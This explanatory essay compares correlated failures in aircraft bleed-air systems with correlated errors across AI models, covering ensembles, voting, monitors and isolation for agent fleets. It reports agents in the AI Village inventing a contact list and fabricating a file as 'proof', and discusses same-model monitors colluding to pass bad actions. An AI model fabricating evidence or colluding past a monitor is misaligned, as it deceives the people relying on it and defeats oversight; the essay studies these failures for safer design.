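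A weak thermostat may handle the normal load for months, so nobody notices the defect until the other channel fails. The Swiss report cites a 2001 bulletin from France's civil aviation authority, which concluded that the failure of the first circuit, whatever its cause, "generated the failure of the second". The failure propagates because the extra demand reaches the remaining channel through the open isolation valve.

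Suppose a channel fails once in 10,000 flights under normal load, and carrying the whole load makes it 20 times as likely to fail, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance of losing both channels is then one in 5 million flights, up from one in 100 million if the extra load had no effect. An aircraft that takes off with one channel already out would lose the other on one flight in 500.

Crews can reduce this risk by using less air. In March 2010, Airbus told A320 crews to watch the temperature of the remaining channel and to switch off one pack or the wing anti-ice if it passed 240 °C, which is 17 degrees below the automatic shutdown. The aircraft can keep its cabin pressure with one pack, so switching one off early is better than losing both.

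A Finnair A320 had this kind of failure on 5 March 2011 while flying from Helsinki to London. *A320, en-route, north of Öland Sweden, 2011*, a summary of the Finnish investigation in the online safety library SKYbrary, explains that the left channel was already out of order at takeoff. The rules allowed the airline to fly the aircraft in this condition for ten days, and this was the eighth day. Nothing had gone wrong on the earlier flights.

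Ten minutes after the aircraft reached its cruising height, the right channel passed 257 °C and shut down. The crew made an emergency descent, during which the channel cooled enough for them to restart it. They then climbed to 25,000 feet, where the channel's temperature rose almost to the limit during the last 20 minutes of the cruise. The investigators thought a second emergency descent had been likely. They found that the fan air valve had failed, and that it and several related parts were extremely dirty and no longer worked within their limits.

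A Swiss A320 lost its right channel in much the same way on 12 September 2013, with 153 passengers on board. Its left channel had failed the evening before. Technicians had planned to test both sides, but they had no spare thermostat, so they postponed the tests and sent the aircraft out with the left channel switched off. Workshop tests after the incident showed that the thermostats from both channels were out of limits, so the first failure had shifted the load to a channel with the same weak part.

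Airbus's advice about shedding load did not clearly apply to this flight. It depended on a warning that appears when a channel fails in the air, but the Swiss crew had taken off with the channel already off. Airbus had rewritten the procedure in April 2013, but the airline did not receive the new version until November.

A crew can also overload a channel by mistake. In August 2000, an A320 left Perth for Adelaide with one valve on the right engine locked shut. That engine could still supply air in normal flight, but the airline's manual was ambiguous, and the crew switched off the engine's bleed. The left channel then had to supply all the air, and it failed. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, found that a faulty thermostat caused the failure.

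On a Boeing 737-400 near Japan in June 2015, a shared defect and extra load together led to the right bleed channel closing. The valves that control cooling air had deteriorated on both engines. According to SKYbrary's *B734, en-route, east northeast of Tanegashima Japan, 2015*, the right-hand valve malfunctioned as its channel took over the left channel's load. A switch meant to limit the temperature at 450 °F (232 °C) also failed, and a second switch, set at 490 °F (254 °C), closed the channel.

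### Recovering on a third source

An aircraft that has lost both engine bleeds can still get air from the APU, because the APU is not affected by ice in an engine's pressure sensor or a clogged thermostat. But the APU can supply bleed air only at lower altitudes, below 22,500 feet on the Finnair A330s, so the crew has to descend before using it. It also cannot keep the wings free of ice.

The two Finnair crews had very different results. On the first A330, the pilots stayed at 39,700 feet for more than five minutes after the second channel failed while they tried to understand the high pressure readings. The cabin altitude (the height at which the outside air has the same pressure as the cabin) passed 9,550 feet and set off a warning. It later exceeded 14,000 feet, and the passenger oxygen masks dropped in the empty cabin.

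The captain also decided against further attempts to restart the channels because the false readings showed high pressure, which might burst a duct. The crew levelled off at 10,800 feet without using the APU's air. The aircraft burned more fuel at that height, so they had to divert to Kuopio.

The pilots of the second flight had read Finnair's bulletin about the first. They started the APU after losing one channel and began to descend about two minutes after losing the other. The cabin altitude peaked at about 10,800 feet, so the oxygen masks did not drop. At about 22,000 feet they switched on the APU's air, and the isolation valve opened to let it reach both packs. They flew on to Helsinki and got both engine bleeds working again about 35 minutes before landing, after the false readings had disappeared.

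The valve therefore helped in the recovery, although it could not prevent the double loss. The warning from the earlier flight also helped, because the aircraft and the fault were practically the same on both flights.

Airbus' *Closing MEL Items* describes a similar recovery on an A330 that took off with one channel not working. The other channel failed at 39,000 feet. The crew restarted it, but it ran for only 20 seconds, and they made an emergency descent. They started the APU at 19,000 feet and restarted the engine bleed at 10,000 feet. The rules for flying with one channel required a working APU, so the airline had kept a third source available in case the second failed.

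### What Airbus changed

The A330 had 58 double bleed losses from 1997 through 2010, according to figures Airbus gave the Finnish investigators. High pressure readings in cruise or descent, as on the two Finnair flights, caused 16 of them. This type of failure first appeared in 2008.

Real pressure surges also cause double losses on the A330. Jolivet and colleagues explain that a worn regulating valve can react too slowly when the engines go to takeoff power. The pressure overshoots, and the overpressure valve may then close too early. Both engines reach takeoff power together, so if both regulating valves are worn, this can happen on both sides at once. Taking off with the packs on reduces the surge because the air has somewhere to go. Airbus also planned to change the pressure at which the overpressure valve closes.

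After the sensors froze, Finnair first replaced them throughout its A330 fleet with others of the same design. This removed any water already inside but left the narrow gap where water collected, so the airline also began regular inspections. The manufacturer then redesigned the sensor, making the gap about 30 times as deep, at 5.2 mm, and replacing the four small holes in the grid with one large one.

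In September 2011, Airbus recommended fitting the new sensor to existing A330s with the affected General Electric engines, but only on engine 1. Finnair had done so on all its A330s by 1 December. Each aircraft then had a different sensor design on each side, which should have prevented ice in the old type from disabling both channels.

The Finnish report does not explain why Airbus chose to replace the sensor on only one engine. Airbus may have wanted the two sides to differ, or it may have had too few new sensors for both. It probably meant the difference to be temporary, since it also made the new sensor standard on new aircraft. Finland's Safety Investigation Authority recommended that Europe's aviation regulator require the new sensor on both engines.

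Airbus introduced a package of improved parts for the A320 in 2008, with a new fan air valve and two new thermostats. By January 2012, more than 70% of the A320 family had it. Jolivet and colleagues report that none of the double losses since then came from failures of the new parts. A few aircraft with the package still lost both channels because of installation problems, such as a leaking pressure line or a clogged filter. The number of double losses had begun to fall on the A320 and the A330, even though the fleets were growing.

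This is good evidence that the changes worked, though it comes from the manufacturer. Airbus also improved maintenance and gave crews the 240 °C limit at about the same time, so the fall does not show how much the new parts achieved by themselves.

### When one mechanic works on both sides

Maintenance can give two channels the same fault even if their parts had no manufacturing defects. Airbus' *Best Maintenance Practices for Redundant Systems* describes two cases, neither involving bleed air. In one, the same staff replaced valves in two hydraulic systems on an A330 and left rubber rings meant only for transport and storage in both. A few days later, both systems leaked, and the aircraft lost them about half an hour apart.

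In the other case, an A320neo's engine caught fire shortly after landing because a mechanic had not tightened a fuel nut correctly. The same staff had worked on both engines 16 days earlier, and the nuts on the second engine were not correctly tightened either, although they had not yet leaked.

Airbus advises airlines to avoid doing the same job on both systems at the same time or, if they can't, to have different people work on each side. It also recommends an extra inspection for such tasks, and testing one system or engine at a time. European and British rules require maintenance organisations to have procedures to avoid repeating an error on identical systems.

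Staggering maintenance probably helps with wear as well. If an airline cleans both thermostat filters on the same day, they get dirty together, and both channels are weakest just when one may have to take over from the other. Cleaning them months apart would keep at least one fairly clean at any time.

Jolivet and colleagues also urge airlines to investigate every fault in a single bleed channel early, even if the crew clears it with a reset, because such faults usually come before a double loss. They consider early investigation the most effective way to prevent a double loss. An unrepaired fault leaves the other channel carrying the load, and the cause of the fault may be present in that channel too.

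### What the service record can measure

The two engines and their ducts were physically separate on all these flights, but the channels were not independent because of identical sensors, similarly worn thermostats and the extra load on the remaining channel.

Engineers mostly learned this from failures in service, and they often knew about a problem before it affected another aircraft. Airbus had identified the frozen sensors as a cause by the end of 2009, a year before the Finnair incidents. But it published its warnings in bulletins meant mainly for airlines' engineers, and pilots tended to read a different series. The Swiss A320 still lacked improved parts that Airbus had offered since 2008. The valves on the Japanese 737 had a known risk of early deterioration, and the fix was optional, according to the JTSB's *Final Report B734 (JA8525) en-route east northeast of Tanegashima Japan*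 (2017).

The BEA told the Finnish investigators that regulators class a double bleed loss as a major failure, and that the number of events seemed consistent with that. A major failure does not have to meet the one-in-a-billion standard for catastrophic failures. The Aviation Safety Council put the A330's rate before the EVA Air incident at less than 3.2 in a million, within a limit of 10 in a million. The Council does not state the unit, but the usual limit for major failures is 10 in a million per flight hour.

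A system can meet this limit even if its channels often fail together. To estimate how often one channel's failure is followed by the other's, engineers would also need to know how many flights lost only one channel and how many took off with one already out. Neither number accompanies the count of 58 double losses on the A330. Official investigations don't provide them either, because they usually begin only after both channels have failed. The third Finnair A330, which lost just one channel, appears in the Finnish report only because it was flying an hour behind an aircraft that lost both.

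## Do different AI models fail on different problems?

For AI models, engineers can easily make the count that is missing for bleed channels. They can give two models the same questions and record each time one or both fail.

A second model can take over from the first, as the remaining engine's bleed system does, or it can check the first model's work. To take over, it has to be right when the first model is wrong, but to catch the error as a checker, it only has to give a different answer. If one model reads a €1,500 invoice as €15,000 and another reads it as €150, the second would be useless as a replacement, but the mismatch would still stop the payment.

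### When both models are wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It uses the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a site that hosts AI models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard.

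When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on HuggingFace and 60% on HELM. Picking wrong answers at random would give about 13% and 33%, because most of the HuggingFace questions have ten options and HELM's have four. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore have missed the error about half the time when both were wrong.

More accurate models had more overlap in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for which company made them. Some of this overlap may be harmless. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and a good model may be more likely to give those. When a model stops making obvious mistakes, most of its remaining errors are plausible answers.

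Kim and colleagues also tested models as checkers by using one model's answers as the answer key. Each checker overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Some checkers overrated models from their own company by an especially wide margin.

The 42% and 60% do not show how often both models are wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites figures from the same research that take this into account. Pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on 17.7% of all HuggingFace questions and 9.2% of all HELM questions. HELM's rate was about half as high, even though its models' errors overlapped more, because its models made fewer mistakes.

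### The formula for joint error

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how far two models' errors fall on the same cases. It is zero when they overlap no more than chance would predict. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the rate at which both models would err if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap. Gorbett and colleagues use this formula for false claims that two models both accept. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it is exact for any pair of models.

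If one model misreads 10% of a company's invoices, a better one misreads 5%, and their errors are independent, both fail on 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of invoices. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors adds 0.3 × √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2 percentage points. Both models then fail on about 2.5% of invoices, about five times as many.

In a batch of 1,000 invoices, the better model misreads 50. The weaker model would read 45 of those correctly if the two models' errors were independent, but only about 25 if the errors had a correlation of 0.3. The share of invoices that both models misread cannot exceed the better model's 5% error rate, and would reach it at a correlation of about 0.69.

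The risk that both models misread the same invoice can fall even while the correlation between their errors rises. Suppose newer models halve both error rates, to 5% and 2.5%, and the correlation increases to 0.4. The rate of shared errors drops from 2.5% to 1.5%. The company should prefer the new pair, although its weaker model correctly reads only about 41% of the invoices that the better one misreads, down from 51%.

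### Does a model from another company help?

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims from five datasets. For most of their comparisons, they used probes rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers that label a claim true or false based on the activity inside a model.

Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

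The formula shows why the benefit was so small. Among the three families with more than one model, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation term from 4.9% of false claims to 3.8%, but the other term, which depends only on the error rates, rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models shared a family.

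Two studies of written answers also found small differences between model families. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from or contradicts the other. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 15 models a mixed set of questions and a harder set.

| Test | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
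|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims (probes) | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Kohli, pairs of sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Kohli's three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

A different model is still better than another copy of the same one, at least when the models are about equally good. Chen compared three answers from the best single model with one answer from each of three models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 among the copies and 0.42 among the different models. Combining answers from the different models gave the right answer 2.7 percentage points more often, on average, than combining answers from the copies. On mathematics the gain was 2.0 points, which could have been due to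 chance.

Companies can also choose models by how differently they write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Texts built in similar ways compress better together. Of the 501,942 possible groups of five models, they tested the 200 most diverse on ten unrelated sets of questions. A majority vote in these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 in equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but the method needs no answer key to choose the models.

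Researchers can also catch some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both statements, both are wrong about one of them. When adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset. It misses errors where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

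### Where shared errors come from

Shared ancestry is the best-supported explanation for why models fail on the same problems. On HuggingFace, Kim and colleagues found that two models with the same base architecture gave the same wrong answer 7.6 percentage points more often, and two from the same company 6.6 points more often. On HELM, two of Meta's Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

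However, it isn't always publicly known whether two models share ancestry. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A company that bought both would have thought it had two independent suppliers.

It is also well established that some questions mislead models in general, since apparently unrelated models choose the same wrong answer far more often than chance. It is less clear why those questions are misleading, but they are not simply the ones that people find hard. Kohli had 100 human judgements for each question, and grouping the questions by how much people disagreed explained only 6.8% of the gap between the models' vote and a vote by independent models, or 13.5% with finer groups.

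The format of a test can also contribute to shared errors. When Kohli asked the nine models to choose the better of two responses, all of them leaned towards the one labelled A, despite a prompt designed to prevent this. Ali (2026) found in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* that, after overall skill, the largest pattern in 24 models' errors was a preference for certain answer letters. But that pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

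Shared errors could plausibly come from overlapping training data, similar training methods or distillation, in which a company trains one model on another's outputs. Researchers have only inferred these causes, and Tieman and Markou offer them only as their intuition. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently gave some of the same wrong answers to science questions. Those errors could come from biases in the training data, common misconceptions or flaws in the questions, and Ding's test does not separate these. To isolate the effect of data, researchers would have to train models that differ only in their data, which none of these studies did.

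### Why pairs cannot predict a whole group

A company that adds models in the hope of avoiding shared errors would need to know their co-failure rate, which is the share of cases that every model gets wrong. Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine this rate for three or more models. The table shows an example with three models, A, B and C, and two sets of four questions.

| Question | Wrong in the first set | Wrong in the second set |
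|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both sets, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as would happen if their errors were independent. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero, but the co-failure rate is zero in the first set and 25% in the second.

A majority vote gives the opposite ranking, because it fails on three questions in the first set and only one in the second. A company therefore has to measure the failure that matters for its own system, whether that is a wrong majority or the failure of every model.

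Chen then measured the co-failure rate of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics questions, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%, and a version that used each pair's own correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such questions, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%.

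The gap grew with the number of models. In random groups, the prediction was right for two models and about two and a half times too low for all 67. Chen explains this with a small share of questions, π, that defeat every model. If each of m models fails independently on a share α of the other questions, then

co-failure rate = π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

If π is 5% and α is 20%, two models both fail on 8.8% of questions, and five all fail on 5.03%. Adding more models barely lowers the rate further because, as with the beta factor, the shared cause keeps it from falling below 5%.

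Chen found the same pattern in programming, where all 18 models failed on the same 5 of 63 difficult problems. For each multiple-choice science question, by contrast, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. Chen then removed the options from some of these questions and asked 18 models to write their own answers. All 18 failed on the same 10 of 79 questions, according to a panel of five AI judges.

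The smaller group probably explains part of that change, but guessing must explain some of it too. When dozens of models choose from a few options, at least one will often be right by luck. An agent that reads an amount from an invoice has no list of options, so multiple-choice tests may underestimate how often all the agents in a group would fail.

### Votes that lose to one good model

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

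The group also included some weak models, two of which scored below 60%, but they explain only part of the result. The average model was right on about 75% of the questions, and if 15 such models made independent errors, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. The vote still beat the average model, so it would help a company that didn't know which model was best.

Kohli expresses the same problem as a number of effective votes. For k models with average correlation ρ, it is

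k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Nine models whose errors have an average correlation of 0.39 count as about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could raise that to at most 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Their combined vote scored 0.2 points higher than the best single model on that test, but lower than the best single model on three others.

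Kohli's tests also show that higher correlation doesn't always mean higher risk. On the hardest test, the vote was right 72% of the time, 22 points below what independent models would have achieved. On an easier test, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, but the models made far fewer errors, so the vote was right 93% of the time and the shortfall was only 7 points.

Agreement was still informative. On the hardest test, all nine models agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9% of them. When at least one model disagreed, the majority answer was wrong 37% of the time. A company that sent every disagreement to an employee would catch many errors, but it could not assume that unanimous answers were correct.

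### Could the answer keys be wrong?

If an answer key is wrong, good models can all give the right answer and all be marked wrong, so they appear to fail together. This affects accurate models most, because wrong keys account for a larger share of their few recorded errors. Kim and colleagues treated the leaderboards' answers as correct, so wrong keys could explain some of the extra overlap in errors among accurate models.

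Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of over 12,000 questions. On 160 questions, no model matched the answer key. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer that was marked wrong. In six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was right, so when nearly every model gives the same "wrong" answer, there is reason to suspect the question.

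Faulty answer keys are a much weaker explanation for the overlap between pairs of models. In Bradley's data, the two models in a typical pair missed about 4,600 of the same questions, and Bradley considered the official answer correct in most cases.

Manrique and colleagues inspected their hardest questions, five of which all 15 models had missed. One of the five relied on a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a disputed legal doctrine. Only the other two look like clear shared mistakes. In those, the right answer was "both" or "none", and the models chose a more specific option.

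Chen regraded all the outputs because an early grading program had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, but does not report checking the mathematics answer keys. The statistical model predicted about seven mathematics questions that all the AI models would miss, and there were 17. If ten of those had faulty keys, the excess would disappear. Faulty keys are less likely to explain the programming result, because Chen kept only problems whose known solution passed the tests, but that result rests on only five problems.

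Kohli's answer key is the majority view of 100 people, so a model could be marked wrong for a reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Gorbett and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.28 between models' written answers on a set of simple factual statements with almost no labelling errors.

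Forecasts are scored against actual events, so they don't need an answer key. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts and reports an average error correlation of 0.77. That figure overstates how similar the models are, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Faulty answer keys probably inflate the number of questions that every model misses, but they cannot explain all the shared error.

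### From answers to actions

Most of these tests use single questions with one right answer. Reading an amount or approving a payment is a similar task, so the test results are a reasonable guide to those steps. They are a poorer guide to long tasks, in which an agent chooses tools, sees what they return and can correct itself.

Agents' failures also seem more random. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines 22 models that each tried 108 tasks three times, and attributes some failures to chance differences between runs. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time, even when every tool worked. Random errors are less likely to coincide, so a second agent may rescue more tasks than the question tests suggest.

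Other weaknesses look more widely shared. In 1,920 trials, Kraishan put faults into the tools of six models from three families. The agents responded to error messages but tended to accept bad data in the expected format. If the example company's supplier register returned the wrong account number in the right format, agents from several companies might all pay it.

In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini-3-Pro come from different companies, but omitting a required tool call accounted for more than half of each model's failures. They may have failed on different tasks, so one might still catch the other's omissions.

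*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) comes closer to measuring co-failure, because 19 coding agents built on 14 models attempted the same 500 software repairs. There were some supposedly easy repairs that every agent failed. But a faulty test, like a wrong answer key, can mark correct work as wrong, so these cases count as shared failures only if the tests were sound.

The example company could measure the overlap directly by running both agents on 2,000 past invoices whose correct amounts it knows. If both agents fail on the same invoices about 2.5% of the time, it would see around 50 joint errors, enough for a useful estimate. It would have to repeat the test whenever a supplier updated either model, and the estimate would cover only the kinds of invoice in the sample.

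## What isolation still achieves when the fault is shared

A company that finds its two agents misreading the same invoices still has to decide whether to isolate them from each other. Supporters of isolation cite faults that spread from one agent to another, while critics cite copies that failed together although nothing passed between them. Both kinds of failure happen, and the two sides disagree mainly because they want different things from isolation.

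Engineers may want isolation to stop a fault from spreading, to limit the damage each agent can do, or to keep a working substitute for an agent that fails. A closed path stops a fault from spreading even if the agent on the other side has the same defect. A spending limit on each agent holds even if many agents fail at once. Only the third aim requires agents to fail independently, because the substitute has to be working when the other agent fails.

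*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives figures for two steps that each fail 5% of the time. If a task needs both steps, independent failures would cause 9.75% of tasks to fail. The correlation measured in the study lowers this to 8.3%, because more of the failures occur in the same tasks. But if the second step were a backup for the first, the same correlation would raise the chance of both failing from 0.25% to 1.67%.

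### Ten agents and two ways to lose them all

Suppose a company runs ten identical agents. In any month, each has a 1% chance of a fault of its own, such as a false belief picked up from a bad document, and that fault spreads to all ten with probability 0.5. A shared fault, such as a bad update, strikes all ten with a probability of 0.2% a month. The chance that all ten fail is then about

(10 × 0.01 × 0.5) + 0.002 = 0.052, or 5.2%.

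Adding the probabilities counts a month with two such events twice, so the result is slightly too high. If the events are independent, the figure is 1 − (0.995¹⁰ × 0.998), or 5.08%. Both calculations ignore the negligible chance that ten separate faults coincide.

Closing every path between the agents cuts the risk to 0.2%. Further isolation gains nothing, because the remaining risk does not use a path.

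The gain from isolation depends on the proportion of faults that are shared. In this example, each agent has a 1.2% monthly risk from its own and shared faults, and shared faults account for 0.2 percentage points of that, or 17%. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the share is typically 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher when components have the same environment, design or maintenance. The table keeps the 1.2% fixed and varies the shared part.

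| Share of faults that strike all ten | All fail, paths open | All fail, paths closed | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.8% | 0.06% | 99% |
| 17% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 96% |
| 50% | 3.6% | 0.6% | 83% |
| 92% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 30% |

Isolation is clearly worth having even when half the faults are shared. The critics' case against it is strong only near the bottom of the table, where most faults are shared, but agents that run on the same model may well belong there. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports an association of 0.92 between the failures of two agents that share a model.

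Faults may also spread more easily between agents that share a model. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that agents with the same blind spots are less able to correct an error they receive. The 0.5 in the example could therefore be higher for copies than for a mixed group, which would make closed paths more useful for copies.

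Real faults sometimes spread to several of the ten agents but not all of them. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), US Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee model a fleet in which each faulty agent may pass its fault to others. If each passes it to fewer than one other agent on average, outbreaks stay small. Above one, they can spread to much of the fleet. In a large fleet, an average of 0.8 gives outbreaks of about five agents, and 0.5 gives about two. A company can therefore get much of the benefit of isolation without closing every path between agents. Nagaraj and Lee also find that a shared fault leaves a minimum risk that no amount of segmentation removes. Their parameters are illustrative, and they describe calibration to real deployments as an open problem.

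Isolation is still necessary when agents run on different models. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment with models from several companies, were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Reid and colleagues conclude that a mix of models can weaken such a cascade but may not prevent it. Marking files that an agent had created without a source would have directly targeted the way the error spread.

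### Limits that hold when every agent fails

If each of the ten agents can spend at most €5,000 a month, the company can lose at most €50,000 a month when all ten fail. This limit holds even if the failures share a cause and nobody has diagnosed it correctly.

Closing the paths and limiting spending complement each other. Closing the paths cuts the average number of agents that fail in a month from about 0.57 to about 0.12, which lowers the upper bound on the average monthly loss from about €2,850 to about €600. The worst case is a €50,000 loss either way, and only a lower spending limit or fewer agents would reduce it.

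The period of a spending limit matters as much as the amount. A limit of €5,000 a day per agent allows ten agents to lose €150,000 if nobody notices the fault for three days. The company could add a limit of €20,000 for the whole group, but then four faulty agents could use it up and stop the other six from paying anyone. Faulty agents can therefore affect the others through a shared budget, even if the agents never exchange messages.

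If one hostile document works on every copy, a larger fleet also increases an attacker's possible gain while the effort stays about the same. Under these conditions, the shared risk rises with fleet size in Nagaraj and Lee's model. A company that goes from ten agents to a hundred should therefore lower the limit per agent or add a limit for the group.

The company can easily cap an agent's payments and can sometimes recover a wrong one, but it cannot recover a confidential supplier list once an agent has sent it to a stranger. Nagaraj and Lee treat irreversible harm separately for this reason. In their model, detecting an irreversible action afterwards does not help, so the company has to remove the agent's power to take it or reduce the number of agents exposed.

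In an outage on 21 July 2026, the damage stopped at a boundary between services. Maintenance disrupted the database behind OpenAI's login service, and some people could not sign in to ChatGPT, the developer platform or the coding agent Codex. But according to OpenAI (2026), people who had already signed in could keep using ChatGPT, and the models kept running.

### When the gate has the same fault

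A limit needs a gate that checks an agent's request and allows or refuses it. If the gate is a program that compares an amount with €5,000, a blurred scan cannot mislead it because it does not read the invoice. But a language model used as the gate may read the same scan and make the same mistake as the agent.

Two gates that do equally well on ordinary invoices can therefore stop very different numbers of the agent's mistakes, so the company has to test a gate on those mistakes.

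A gate can also become the weakest part of a well-designed group. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, study three agents and a voter. If m is the chance that at least two agents fail and v the chance that the voter fails, then the chance of a system failure is

v + (1 − v)m.

However many agents the company adds, this cannot fall below v.

The test used web pages listing the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, with about ten runs per chemical for each model. GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 of 87 runs, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, failed in 30 of 90. A majority vote among the three models failed in 1 of 90 runs. The vote protected against the weakest model's failures but did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini alone.

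Their voter only counted answers, so it was unlikely to fail. They calculate that if it failed 5% of the time, the system's estimated failure rate would be 8.3% to 10.8%, compared with 8.2% to 12.6% for Gemini alone. Nine chemicals are too few for precise rates, but the calculation suggests that using a less reliable voter, such as a language model or a tired employee, could remove much of the system's advantage over a single model.

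Fixed rules are the gate least likely to share an agent's fault, but they check only what somebody thought of in advance. A €1,500 invoice misread as €15,000 passes a rule that allows payments up to €20,000. Stricter rules block legitimate work, as Noyan's did.

Rules can still improve a model-based gate when they replace a narrow part of its decisions. Noyan replaced the classifier's decisions on one permission, sending email outside the company, with a fixed list of what to allow. The share of tasks left without a permission they needed fell from 21% to 18%, and the precision of the grants rose from 0.915 to 0.940.

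Unlike a rule, a different model can judge the content of a request, but the faults it shares with the first model limit how much it catches. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* found that using a different model reduced the association between failures, whether or not both models came from the same vendor.

Some of the danger comes from using the same model as both agent and monitor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading AI auditors by their independence. A monitor that runs on the same untrusted model as the agent gets a zero, and a weaker model that engineers trust gets at least a two. Same-model monitoring gets worse if the copies collude, for example by letting each other's bad actions pass. Researchers have tried fixes such as rewording the material before the monitor reads it.

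A hosted model can also change without the company's knowledge. Noyan notes that a provider's update could change how readily such a gate grants permissions, while a small model run from saved weights behaves the same way until the company replaces it.

A human reviewer may know things the models don't, such as that this supplier never bills more than €2,000. But people approve most of what they see, and they have limited time. If ten agents each send a reviewer three requests a day, the reviewer has 30 to check. A shared fault that makes each agent send 30 raises the total to 300. Nagaraj and Lee include this in their model by letting containment weaken in bad periods, when reviewers have too much to check. The gate should therefore refuse any payment that nobody has had time to review.

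It makes sense for the example company to use fixed rules to cap the possible loss, and another model and a person to make losses less frequent. If that model or person makes a mistake, the loss still can't exceed the cap.

### Keeping a shared fault from reaching every agent

Updating one agent before the other nine can limit a fault in the update to that one agent. This works best for faults that appear quickly. If the first agent handles 250 invoices during the trial, a defect that affects one invoice in 50 has a 99% chance of appearing. A defect that affects one in 1,000 has only a 22% chance, so it will probably reach the other nine.

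Staging has to cover data as well as new models. Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, describes two outages in 2025 that began with data. In June, Google Cloud copied a policy update to machines around the world within seconds. Blank fields in the update triggered a software defect that caused errors for about three hours. In November, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, sent an oversized file throughout its network, and the software that processed traffic failed. Both companies had machines in many places but gave them all the same bad data.

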